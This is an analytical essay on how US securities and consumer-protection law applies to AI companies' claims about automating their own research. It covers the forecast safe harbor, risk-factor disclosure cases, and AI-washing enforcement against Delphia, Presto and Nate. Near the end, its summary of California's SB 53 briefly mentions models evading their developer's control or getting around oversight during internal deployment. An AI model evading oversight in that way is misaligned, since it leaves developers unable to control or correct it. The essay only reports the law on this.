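But the reply works better for dental aligners than for AI research. Align's investors could check its praise of China against sales figures a few months later, whereas no company has to publish figures showing how much AI speeds up its research. Often, only the people making the vague claims have seen the evidence. It would be odd for an investor to ignore the head of a leading laboratory saying that self-improvement is a major factor in its progress. Electrek made a cruder version of this point about Tesla, writing that although few reasonable investors take Musk's words seriously,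 many unreasonable ones do.

Even if every investor ignored vague claims, that would only be a reason not to award damages for them. Investors would still not know how much research a company had automated. Narrowing the puffery doctrine would not give them that information either, because a company that feared being sued over the word "transforming" could stop talking about the subject.

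## Forecasts, warnings and the safe harbor

Fear of lawsuits can discourage honest forecasts as well as exaggerated claims. A company that predicts an automated AI researcher by 2028 may turn out to be wrong, and if investors could sue over every missed target, few companies would announce any. Congress tried to prevent this with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which includes a safe harbor that protects certain forecasts from private suits. The safe harbor covers listed companies, but not companies selling shares to the public for the first time.

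### What the safe harbor protects

Congress put almost identical safe harbors into the Securities Act and the Securities Exchange Act, so the safe harbor can defeat claims under both Section 11 and Rule 10b-5. Under the Securities Act version, in the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, forward-looking statements include projections of revenue, capital spending and other financial items, management's plans and objectives for future operations, statements of future economic performance, and the assumptions behind any of these.

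A company's target for automating its own research would normally count as an objective for its operations, but a prediction about the whole field might not. A chief executive's statement that AI will do most of the world's AI research by 2028 is neither a plan nor a financial projection, although the company could argue that it is an assumption behind its plans.

A forward-looking statement can qualify for protection in any of three ways:

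- The company identifies it as a forecast and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the result.
- The statement is immaterial.
- The investor fails to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. If the speaker is a company, the investor must prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement with that knowledge.

The third protection makes suits much harder to win because plaintiffs must prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false, whereas recklessness is enough for most Rule 10b-5 claims. The first protects companies even more. Because any one of the three is enough, several appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, have held that adequate warnings protect a forecast even if the executives did not believe it.

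A meaningful warning about an automated researcher would mention specific obstacles, such as agents that fail on long projects, too little computing power for experiments, or safety rules that could force a pause. "Our plans may not succeed" would be too general, because it would fit any company.

Instead of reciting all this aloud, executives can say that they are making a forecast, that results could differ, and that a readily available document describes the risks. This is why earnings calls usually open with a legal notice. Podcast interviews rarely do, so an executive who gives a target date on a podcast would probably have to rely on the investor failing to prove actual knowledge.

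The safe harbor also creates no duty to update a forecast, even if a listed company announces a 2028 target and concludes a year later that it will miss it. But if the company then repeated the target, it would be making a new statement that it knew was false.

### Where the protection ends

The safe harbor applies only to private suits, so the SEC can still sue over a forecast when investors cannot. It protects a company only if the company was filing regular reports with the SEC when it made the forecast. Congress excluded forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering or a tender offer, and forecasts in financial statements prepared under standard accounting rules.

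Unless the SEC makes an exception, a company also loses safe harbor protection for forecasts about its business for three years after an SEC order or a court judgment in a government case finds that it violated the anti-fraud laws or tells it not to violate them in future. A listed company that settles a case over false AI claims could therefore lose protection for its next forecast about AI.

The safe harbor's most important limit for claims about automation is that it does not cover statements of present or past fact. *Safe Harbor 2001 Scorecard*, a review of early cases by the law firm Paul Weiss, counted 14 decisions in 15 months that rejected the defense because the statement was not a forecast.

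Companies often mix forecasts with claims about the present. Suppose a listed company says, "We are on track to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, because our agents already finish 70% of research projects without help." In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), a case about car production targets, the Ninth Circuit held that merely saying a company is on track to meet a goal is part of the forecast. But the 70% figure is a claim about the present, and no warning about the future would protect it if the true figure were 20%.

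The false figure would probably leave the forecast without safe-harbor protection too. In *Quality Systems*, a case about sales pipelines, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that when a forecast rests on a false statement about the present, hardly any warning would be meaningful unless it admitted that the statement was false.

### What offerings can fall back on

Before 1995, judges had developed a similar protection, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. Under it, a forecast is not misleading if the warnings around it are specific enough that a reasonable investor would not treat the forecast as a promise.

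One well-known case concerned bonds that financed the Trump Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus expressed a belief that the casino would earn enough to cover its debts. It didn't, and bondholders sued. In 1993 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled against them because the prospectus had also warned that the casino was unfinished, had no history of earnings and could pay its debts only if it succeeded. The court required warnings to be tailored to the particular forecast and said boilerplate was not enough.

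Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, explains that both private and public companies can use the doctrine. The exact standard varies between courts, but warnings that satisfy the 1995 Act will almost certainly meet it. The doctrine also generally requires that the company did not intend to deceive investors, so it gives less protection to an executive who privately disbelieves a forecast.

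A company going public can also invoke the SEC's Rule 175, which protects forecasts in certain filings, including registration statements, if they had a reasonable basis and the company made them in good faith. A reasonable basis is harder to show for a prediction of when something will be invented than for a sales forecast based on signed contracts.

### One forecast in three settings

In a hypothetical case, a chief executive says, "By March 2028, we expect to have an AI system that can run a research project from start to finish without human help." A week earlier, the head of research had written in an email that 2031 was more realistic. March 2028 passes without such a system, and investors lose money.

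| Setting | Statutory safe harbor | State of mind an investor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| A private company's livestream | Unavailable, since the company files no reports | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, serious recklessness |
| The registration statement for a first offering | Unavailable, since Congress excluded such offerings | None under Section 11 |
| A listed company's earnings call | Available | Irrelevant if the warnings are meaningful, otherwise actual knowledge |

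OpenAI was in the first position when Altman gave its target dates in October 2025, although he called them only "plausible". The company in the example could invoke the bespeaks caution doctrine, but that would not help if the livestream contained no warnings. Its best defense would be that the chief executive honestly disagreed with the head of research. Investors would also have to prove that they relied on the livestream, which is easier for a venture fund that quoted it in its investment memo than for one that never watched it.

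In the registration statement, honest disagreement is a weaker defense. "We expect" makes the forecast an opinion, so under *Omnicare* it is not false merely because the date passed. But investors could argue they would have wanted to know that the person running the research expected it to take three years longer. The company could reduce this risk by saying that some senior researchers expect a later date and explaining why, or by leaving the date out. Anthropic faced a similar risk with its roadshow forecast that Claude would discover compute multipliers by itself, because the safe harbor does not cover forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering.

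The listed company would probably win if it identified the forecast as such and referred listeners to specific warnings in its annual report. Twitter won a comparable case in the Ninth Circuit in 2022. It had told investors that it was improving an advertising product gradually "over multiple quarters" and was "not there yet". The court held that the safe harbor applied even though Twitter did not disclose the impact of a software bug it knew about.

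If the listed company's warnings were boilerplate, the email would matter more, but it might still not be enough, because it proves only that a senior colleague doubted the date, not that the chief executive knew the forecast was false. Investors would have a much better case if the company had already given the project's computing budget to another team and the chief executive knew that this made the date impossible.

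### Has the SEC changed the rules?

The SEC could extend the safe harbor to initial public offerings without Congress, because the statute allows it to make exceptions to the exclusions. But in January 2024 it adopted a rule denying the protection to special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs). A SPAC is a shell company that raises money from the public and then merges with a private business, which becomes listed without a traditional offering.

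Under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, the SEC wants to make going public easier. In February 2026 Atkins suggested a different safe harbor, for listed companies that do not report how highly publicized events affect their business, according to Corso's *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* (2026). In May he said he would welcome changes to the limits on what companies may say before an offering, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). Neither was a formal proposal.

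The SEC formally proposed two sets of changes on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 27 July, according to Dunshee (2026), of the law firm Cooley. One set would let many more companies use a short registration form, even immediately after going public. It would also let them communicate more freely during later offerings, according to Husch Blackwell's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Public Company Securities Offerings and Reporting Requirements*. These communication rules are separate from the 1995 safe harbor, and there is no sign that the proposal would extend the safe harbor to first offerings. At the end of October, members of Congress were still urging the SEC to withdraw both proposals.

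Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, calculated that under the other proposal, about 81% of the American companies the SEC analyzed could stop including risk factors in their regular reports. New public companies, even very large ones, could avoid the fullest disclosure rules for up to five years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Floats Reducing Issuer Disclosures in Push for More IPOs* (2026). Together, these changes might let a newly listed AI company worth a trillion dollars drop its annual warnings about self-improving models.

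The safe harbor gives a company that wants to make forecasts a reason to keep its warnings, because the company needs specific warnings to protect those forecasts. These warnings usually go in the risk-factor section. Companies that make no forecasts would have less reason to publish warnings.

### When a possible risk has already happened

Warnings can also get a company into trouble. Alphabet warned in its 2017 annual report that concerns about its privacy practices could harm its reputation and results. In 2018 the company discovered a bug that had put the data of thousands of users at risk for three years. An internal memo predicted that disclosure would bring immediate attention from regulators. Alphabet kept the discovery secret and told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Its shares fell when the Wall Street Journal revealed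 the bug later that year.

A lower court dismissed the investors' suit, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021). It reasoned that warnings "entirely of as-yet-unrealized risks" can mislead investors when some of those risks may already have come about. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alphabet's appeal in March 2022 (*SCOTUS won't hear Alphabet's appeal of*, Jim Hamilton's blog, 2022), and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

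The Ninth Circuit went further in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), also known as *In re Facebook*. About 250,000 Facebook users had taken a personality quiz that collected data on more than 30 million people, and much of that data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook employees noticed this in 2015. The company warned in its annual report, filed in February 2017, that improper access to user data "could" harm its business and reputation.

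Facebook argued that its risk warning was accurate because its business had not yet suffered when it filed the report. The majority disagreed. It said that presenting improper access as purely hypothetical "when that exact risk had already transpired" could mislead investors, even if nobody yet knew how much harm would follow. The court also refused to apply the safe harbor because Facebook's broad warnings did not meaningfully acknowledge the known problem.

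Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented on this point. He read the warnings as describing possible damage to Facebook's business, not whether improper access had occurred, and noted that newspapers had already reported much of the story. He would have distinguished *Alphabet*, where an internal memo had predicted specific consequences. Rubens, Kramer and Liu (2025) likewise argued that risk factors are "inherently forward-looking" and that reasonable investors do not read them as a history of the company.

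The majority's approach better reflects how people use warnings, though Bumatay had a point about the wording. If a restaurant's undercooked chicken made forty diners ill and the owner warned the next day that it "could" make diners ill, the warning would not be a literal lie. Diners would still feel deceived, because they would have assumed that the owner would mention any earlier illnesses.

The Justice Department supported the investors when Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that a risk factor can falsely imply that the risk has not happened. The Court heard the case on 6 November 2024 but dismissed it 16 days later without deciding the question, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands. In February 2026, the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) let the claims over the risk factors proceed. Facebook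 had argued that nobody would try to deceive the public through risk factors "buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers". The judge replied that such filings exist to inform the market.

Other appeals courts have been more favourable to companies. In an unpublished 2015 decision about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit held that risk factors are meant to warn of future harm, not to describe problems a company already has. The Third Circuit took a middle position in a 2017 case about the surgical implant maker Globus Medical. Globus had warned that losing distributors could reduce its sales, without disclosing that it had already dropped one. The court ruled for Globus because the company had warned of lower sales, and the investors had not shown that sales were already falling.

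### A warning about missed acceleration

These differences matter for a company that warns it "may not identify" a significant acceleration of its research until afterwards. Suppose the company discovers in March that its research sped up sharply the previous summer without anyone noticing, and then repeats the same warning in April.

In the Ninth Circuit, investors would have a good argument that the April warning was misleading. Under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, the company would probably win. In the Third Circuit, the result could depend on the rest of the sentence. A warning only that the company might miss an acceleration would describe something that had already happened. If the company had warned that missing one could delay its safeguards and damage its business, it could argue, as Globus did, that no damage had occurred.

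The company did nothing wrong by using the same words before March, because a company can't disclose that it has missed something until it finds out. The date of discovery would therefore be crucial, but it would be easy to dispute because evidence of an acceleration tends to accumulate gradually, through benchmark results and reports from staff. One analyst might be convinced in January while the executives are still arguing in June about whether the change was "significant".

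Investors would also have to show that the omission was material. In *Alphabet*, the Ninth Circuit relied partly on SEC guidance about cybersecurity disclosures, as Davis Polk noted. The SEC has no comparable guidance on AI research automation, so investors would need other evidence, such as the safety measures the company planned to adopt once research accelerated.

Anthropic sensibly corrected its warning before its registration statement took effect and Section 11 applied. A listed company that left outdated wording in a quarterly report could argue that it had been careless rather than dishonest, but that argument would not protect an issuer under Section 11.

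A simpler response is a general disclaimer. After the *Alphabet* ruling, Morrison Foerster's *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures* advised companies to consider stating that listing a risk does not mean it hasn't already happened. It also advised them not to report "no material changes" when a risk had materialized. The second piece of advice is sound, but a general disclaimer may not be enough. It gives investors less information than Facebook's disclosure that hacking and phishing had hit its systems before, and the Ninth Circuit still found Facebook's warnings about other improper access misleading.

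### Should the law protect these forecasts?

The best argument for broad protection is that investors will form expectations anyway, and management's view is usually better informed than theirs. Amanda Rose, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, wrote to the SEC that the exclusion for first offerings stops management from making nearly all public projections, which harms reasonable investors. Her argument is especially strong for AI companies, whose value depends heavily on what their models will be able to do in a few years. The public is better off knowing if a company expects to automate most of its research by 2028.

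Dated forecasts also make companies easier to question. OpenAI published its data on the AI research intern when a public deadline arrived, and outsiders might have seen none of that data without the deadline.

The experience with SPACs is a warning against simply extending the safe harbor. Investors got more information, but much of it was worthless. Many companies that merged with SPACs in 2020 and 2021 believed that the safe harbor covered them, and some with little or no revenue forecast billions of dollars in sales that never came.

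Forecasts about automated research could be worse than sales forecasts, because it is at least easy to see when a sales forecast was wrong. A company that promises an "automated researcher" can usually choose a definition that its system meets. The safe harbor also doesn't require the company to announce that the date has slipped. Meaningful warnings are easy to supply, since a risk-factor section as long as Anthropic's will include one that matches almost any disappointment.

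The SEC could address both concerns by making protection depend on whether outsiders can check the forecast. It could protect a target date, even in an initial public offering, if the company defined the milestone, described its current evidence and promised to report any change to the date. An executive who knew the forecast was false would lose the protection, even if the warnings were good. The SEC can already add protection by rule, but removing protection that the statute gives listed companies would probably take an act of Congress. Some companies would respond by giving no dates, but investors would lose little if nobody could have checked those forecasts anyway.

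## Enforcement against false claims about AI

Government agencies can win cases over false claims in which private investors would probably lose. The SEC and federal prosecutors can demand a company's internal messages before they accuse it of anything, and they don't have to show that any investor relied on the claim or lost money. So far they have mostly used these powers against small companies for AI washing, or making false or exaggerated claims about how a company uses AI or what its AI can do.

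### Delphia and Global Predictions

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers that served ordinary savers online. One of them, Delphia, had said since 2019 that its AI learned from data its clients shared, and that this helped it pick successful companies "before everyone else". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia had no such technology.

SEC staff discovered the problem while examining Delphia, as they can with any registered adviser. According to Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024), Delphia admitted to them in July 2021 that it had never used client data and had no algorithm for doing so. It corrected its official brochure the next month but kept making the claim elsewhere until August 2023, including in emails telling new clients that their data was helping to train its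 algorithm. The SEC blamed a process for approving advertisements in which several employees and consultants took part without clear responsibilities.

Delphia paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Days later its chief executive, Andrew Peek, called the SEC's announcement "more of a marketing stunt", according to the Canadian business site The Logic. Peek conceded that some marketing sentences about client data were mistaken, but wrote that Delphia was using advanced machine learning to forecast companies' results. He may be right about the models, but that doesn't answer the SEC's point about client data, because a company with real AI can still make false statements about what the AI does.

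Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". It could not produce documents to support the claim, so the SEC did not have to show that another firm had a better claim to the title. Global Predictions paid $175,000, also without admitting wrongdoing.

Both cases ended in settlements, and neither applies easily to AI developers. The SEC relied on advertising rules for investment advisers, whom its examiners can inspect. They have no similar right to inspect an AI laboratory.

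### Presto Automation

The Presto case is more useful because it involved an ordinary company selling shares. Presto sold technology to restaurants and listed on the Nasdaq in September 2022 by merging with a SPAC. Its main AI product, Presto Voice, took orders at drive-throughs. In five registration statements filed between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed the product "eliminat[es] human order taking".

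The SEC found in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) that Presto's AI ordering product did not work as the company had claimed. Presto's own software transcribed customers' speech, and workers in the Philippines, India and elsewhere read the text and entered every order. A better version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person for about 70% of orders. Before September 2022, every unit in restaurants ran on a system owned by another company, Hi Auto, although Presto's filings referred to "our technology".

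Presto also told investors that Presto Voice had "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. An order that someone in Manila typed in by hand therefore counted as having no intervention. Presto did not explain the measure until December 2023, when the average for its own technology was 85% even by that definition.

An AI laboratory could mislead investors in the same way with an accurate figure. It might report that 95% of its agents' experiments finish "without researcher intervention" while contractors, whom it does not count as researchers, repair the agents' code overnight. The Presto order suggests that the figure's accuracy would not be a defence if investors would naturally understand the phrase differently and the company had not explained it.

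The SEC's best evidence came from Presto's own executives. In October 2022, one advised colleagues not to mention an "automation rate" to customers because the term implied that nobody was supervising the system. In January 2023, another complained that Presto was reporting accuracy above 95% to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". To show that the omission was material, the SEC cited an analyst who covered Presto's shares and had not known how much of the work people were doing until the company disclosed it in November 2023.

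Those messages might have supported a charge of deliberate fraud, but the SEC chose one that is easier to prove. Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act prohibits obtaining money through a material falsehood or half-truth when offering or selling securities, and the SEC has to prove only negligence. If a company made an honest mistake in calculating how much of its code AI writes and used the figure to sell stock, that would not be fraud under Rule 10b-5. The SEC could still sue under Section 17(a)(2) if a careful company would have caught the error.

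The SEC also charged Presto with having no proper system for checking its filings. Nobody at the company was formally responsible for their accuracy. A listed AI company that states in its annual report what share of its code AI writes needs to make someone responsible for checking that figure, and that person should probably not be the engineer whose tool looks better when the figure is high.

Presto had received about $59 million from two share sales while making these claims, but it paid no penalty. Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) notes that the SEC cited the company's poor finances and cooperation. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. By then it had lost its Nasdaq listing and defaulted on a loan. The investment firm Remus Capital and others bought the business, which now sells drive-through AI as Presto Phoenix,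 according to Restaurant Technology News' *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (2025).

### Nate's automation rate

The closest parallel to a false claim about research automation is the case against Albert Saniger, who founded a shopping app called Nate in 2018. The app was supposed to let people buy from any online shop with one tap, while AI chose the size, filled in the address and paid. Saniger raised more than $42 million from venture capital funds and other investors between 2020 and 2021.

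Before a venture fund invested $4 million in Nate, one of its employees asked for the company's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". According to the SEC's complaint (2025), Saniger replied in February 2020 that the success rate was 93% to 97%, ignoring problems such as declined cards and assuming that Nate's users represented the entire world. He said the rate was above 99% on the sites its target customers used most.

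The SEC alleges that people were completing nearly every order by hand at the time. When Saniger raised about $34 million more in 2021, he allegedly told investors that the company's neural networks could use websites as shoppers do. That June, as the round was closing, an employee confirmed to him in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

Saniger's caveats resemble the definitions an honest company would give. It is sensible, for example, to leave declined cards out of a measure of automation. But if the SEC is right, Saniger's percentages weren't based on any measurement, so the caveats could not explain them.

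Trying the product didn't help the investors. The same fund employee successfully bought something through the app. According to the complaint, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those investors' orders quickly. An investor visiting an AI laboratory could be similarly fooled by watching an agent finish an experiment that staff had prepared or quietly corrected.

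Federal prosecutors charged Saniger at the same time. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York put the true automation rate at "effectively zero percent" in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Nate had bought some AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees that the data was a trade secret. Similar records could help in other cases, because an internal dashboard that contradicts what the chief executive tells investors is about the best possible evidence of scienter. Secrecy alone would be much weaker evidence, since AI developers have good commercial reasons to hide how their research works.

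In June 2022, the technology news site The Information questioned Nate's use of AI. Nate shut down the following January, and its investors lost nearly everything. Saniger had sold $3 million of his own shares. He faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC is also seeking penalties, repayment of his gains and a ban on running public companies. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported in December that he had pleaded not guilty and was free on a $250,000 bond that let him live in Spain. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

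The gap between 93% and zero makes this an easy case if prosecutors can prove what they allege. Presto is a better guide to disputes over AI research, which will usually be about smaller gaps, such as whether AI wrote 90% or 82% of the code, and about what counts as AI's work.

### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before advertising them to customers. The FTC developed this rule in a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy and explained it in a policy statement in the 1980s. Customers who read a specific claim assume that the company has evidence for it, so making the claim without evidence is deceptive. A company that says "tests prove" something must have those tests. More generally, the amount of evidence required depends on factors such as the type of claim, the harm if it is false and the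 cost of testing it.

The rule requires a company to have evidence before it makes a claim. A company that advertised that its coding agents had tripled the speed of its own research, and only then surveyed its researchers, would have broken the rule even if they all confirmed the figure. In a securities case, by contrast, the other side would have to show that the claim was false or misleading.

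Workado, formerly called Content at Scale, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text. The FTC also alleged that Workado claimed to have trained the model on a wide range of text, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when it had trained the model to classify only academic writing. A company that measured a sixfold gain on one well-chosen coding project and advertised it as a general improvement could have a similar problem.

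The FTC made its order against Workado final on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado paid no fine, but it may no longer make claims about how well its detector works unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

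Nobody knows exactly what evidence would satisfy the FTC for a claim about automated research. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) noted that standards for AI performance claims were still developing. Editor logs should be enough to support a claim about the share of code that AI writes. Staff impressions are much weaker evidence for a claim about speed, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The FTC could reasonably argue that any AI company should know about that result.

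The FTC has also become more sympathetic to AI companies. In December 2024 it finalized an order banning Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, from offering AI-generated reviews. A year later, under new leadership, the agency set that order aside. This was its first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Under the plan, the FTC was to review its past orders and undo, where appropriate, any that unduly burden AI innovation.

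In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC reasoned that Rytr had not broken the law merely because customers might misuse its tool. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had argued in an earlier dissent that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and typewriters. This reasoning doesn't protect companies that exaggerate what their AI can do, which Rytr was not accused of. The FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI", and it had finalized the Workado order only four months before it set aside the one against Rytr. The FTC seems to have narrowed its policy, focusing less on how people might use AI while still pursuing false advertising.

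### Private suits

Investors bring AI-related cases more often than the agencies do. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks securities class actions with Stanford Law School, counted seven AI-related suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. Besides AI washing, the suits allege that some companies overstated demand for their AI products or hid the threat AI posed to their business.

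Investors have fared poorly. The early rulings all favored the companies at least in part, and GigaCloud's settlement was small for such a case. Those outcomes don't show that the companies told the truth. The investors suing Innodata and GitLab, for example, had to rely on published material and former employees. If private investors had sued Presto early on, they would not have had the executives' messages on which the SEC built its case.

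### What the SEC is looking for now

On 30 October 2026, the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining AI companies' corporate disclosures (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). He said he wanted investors to "know what they're getting into" and that if companies failed to make accurate disclosures, "enforcement will be present".

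The interview took place four days after Anthropic published its S-1, but financial worries prompted it. Technology shares had fallen that week because companies were spending so much on AI, and investors feared that circular deals, in which AI companies finance one another's purchases, had inflated a bubble. A claim about research automation could still fall within Woodcock's remit. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reported that his lawyers were looking for fraud by people who use AI to dupe others on social media and by companies that don't properly disclose how they use AI.

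Most recent enforcement has targeted cruder fraud. In September 2026 the SEC sued over schemes in which promoters on WhatsApp persuaded people to invest through fake AI trading systems. Hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026). *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) covers one suit, in which the SEC alleged that two shell entities impersonated advisers at well-known financial firms, promoted AI trading signals that did not exist, and took $12.5 million from more than 300 people.

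The agency is also bringing fewer cases. The SEC (2026) reported that it filed 348 enforcement actions and obtained orders for $1.095 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. It had filed 456 actions the year before and 583 in fiscal 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Civil penalties fell from $2.1 billion in 2024 to $343 million. The SEC's leaders say case counts are a bad way to judge enforcement, and the agency returned $731 million to harmed investors, nearly three times as much as the year before. WilmerHale expects the SEC's enforcement division to become more active, with a focus on fraud, small investors and charges against individuals.

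A blatant lie by a laboratory's chief executive would suit those priorities well, unlike a dispute over whether output per engineer rose 15-fold or 45-fold, which would require months of technical work and might end in an argument about definitions. But the sums at stake could make such a dispute worth pursuing, since Anthropic raised about 1,900 times as much in its share sale as Nate raised in total.

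Employees may be the most likely source of a case, because they can see the company's internal dashboards. The SEC paid more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers in fiscal 2026, according to WilmerHale. Awards are normally 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects, but only when sanctions exceed $1 million. An employee of a trillion-dollar company could therefore become rich from an award, but reporting a violation as small as Delphia's would earn nothing.

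None of the cases described here concerned a frontier developer's claims about its own research. An investigation into such claims could be under way without public knowledge, because the SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was looking into whether OpenAI had misled investors, after the board briefly removed Altman and accused him of not being consistently candid. That inquiry reportedly focused on communications by Altman and other leaders, not on automated research.

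Existing law may therefore be adequate, as some lawyers would say, but enforcement is slow. Mayer Brown saw the Delphia case as applying an old rule, "say what you do, and do what you say". But Saniger allegedly gave his false percentages in February 2020, and the SEC did not sue him until April 2025. If a laboratory misreported how fast AI was improving itself, a correction five years later would come too late to be of much use.

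### Whom enforcement can reach

Staying private doesn't protect a company from enforcement, as the earlier case against Theranos showed. In *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), the SEC described Nate as "a privately held technology startup". But false claims in private pitches are harder to find. Nate's investors had no regular public filings to compare with its pitch, and no outside analysts followed its shares.

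Rule 10b-5 requires that a statement be made "in connection with" the purchase or sale of a security, which raises the question of whether statements in podcasts and essays qualify. In 1964 Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company, issued a press release playing down rumours of a large ore discovery in Canada. Four days later it announced a major find. In 1968 the Second Circuit held that it did not matter that the company was not trading its own shares at the time. It was enough that the company had spoken in a way reasonably calculated to influence the investing public.

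A podcast interview with the head of a listed company could easily meet that standard. An unlisted laboratory's shares don't trade publicly, so the SEC would have to connect the claim to a particular transaction. Suppose the laboratory's chief executive says on a podcast that AI agents do 90% of its research, when internal data shows 40%. If the company is raising money and sends the episode to venture funds, the connection is obvious. There may be no case if it last raised money a year ago and has no plans to raise more.

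Large AI companies raise money frequently and let employees sell shares between rounds, so their claims about automation are often made close to a securities transaction. A share buyback could give a company a reason to understate automation, because employees who believed that research was moving slowly might sell their shares for too little. The SEC would probably need to prove scienter in that case, since Section 17(a)(2), which doesn't require it, covers only those who obtain money by selling securities.

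Executives are most exposed while their company is preparing to sell shares to the public, when even a true statement can be unlawful if it amounts to an unauthorized sales pitch. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, shortly before the company's first share sale. Google responded by reproducing the whole article in its registration statement, which made the founders' remarks subject to Section 11. It also warned that it might have to buy back shares if a court decided that the interview had broken the rules.

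The exception for ordinary business information might cover a post giving the share of a company's code that AI wrote last month, if the company regularly published that figure. It probably would not cover a new prediction that the company's models will soon design their successors, because the exception excludes forecasts by companies that don't yet file regular reports.

False claims aimed at policymakers are the hardest to enforce against. A laboratory might exaggerate how much of its development is automated to win public funding, or understate it to avoid regulation. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material matter is a crime, and so is lying to Congress under oath or in a formal investigation. But those laws usually don't cover an essay or newspaper article addressed to the general public. The FTC's requirement that companies have evidence for a claim before making it applies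 to advertising, which the First Amendment protects much less strongly than political argument.

If a listed company publishes a false essay about its progress in automating AI development, the SEC can act on behalf of any shareholders who read it. Any benefit to lawmakers who read it would be incidental. If the company is unlisted and isn't selling anything at the time, the essay may break no securities or consumer law, although California now bans the largest AI developers from making certain false statements about catastrophic risk.

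## What AI safety laws already require companies to report

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report on the dangers of their most powerful models, including those they use only internally. It also bans false statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone is buying shares or products. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union has its own rules. None of the three specifically requires a company to report how much of its research AI does or how much AI speeds it up, but a company may have to reveal some of this when it describes the risks.

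### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who trains such a model has some duties, but the strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies qualify, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

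A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it manages the risks of internal deployment, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

The company must also publish a report on each new frontier model it releases, including a summary of its risk assessments. Letting employees use a model doesn't count as releasing it. For internal deployment, a large developer must instead send summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Only staff who need the summaries may see them, and the public can't request them under the state's public records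 law.

The information about automation in these summaries depends on how the law defines catastrophic risk. The definition covers the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's control.

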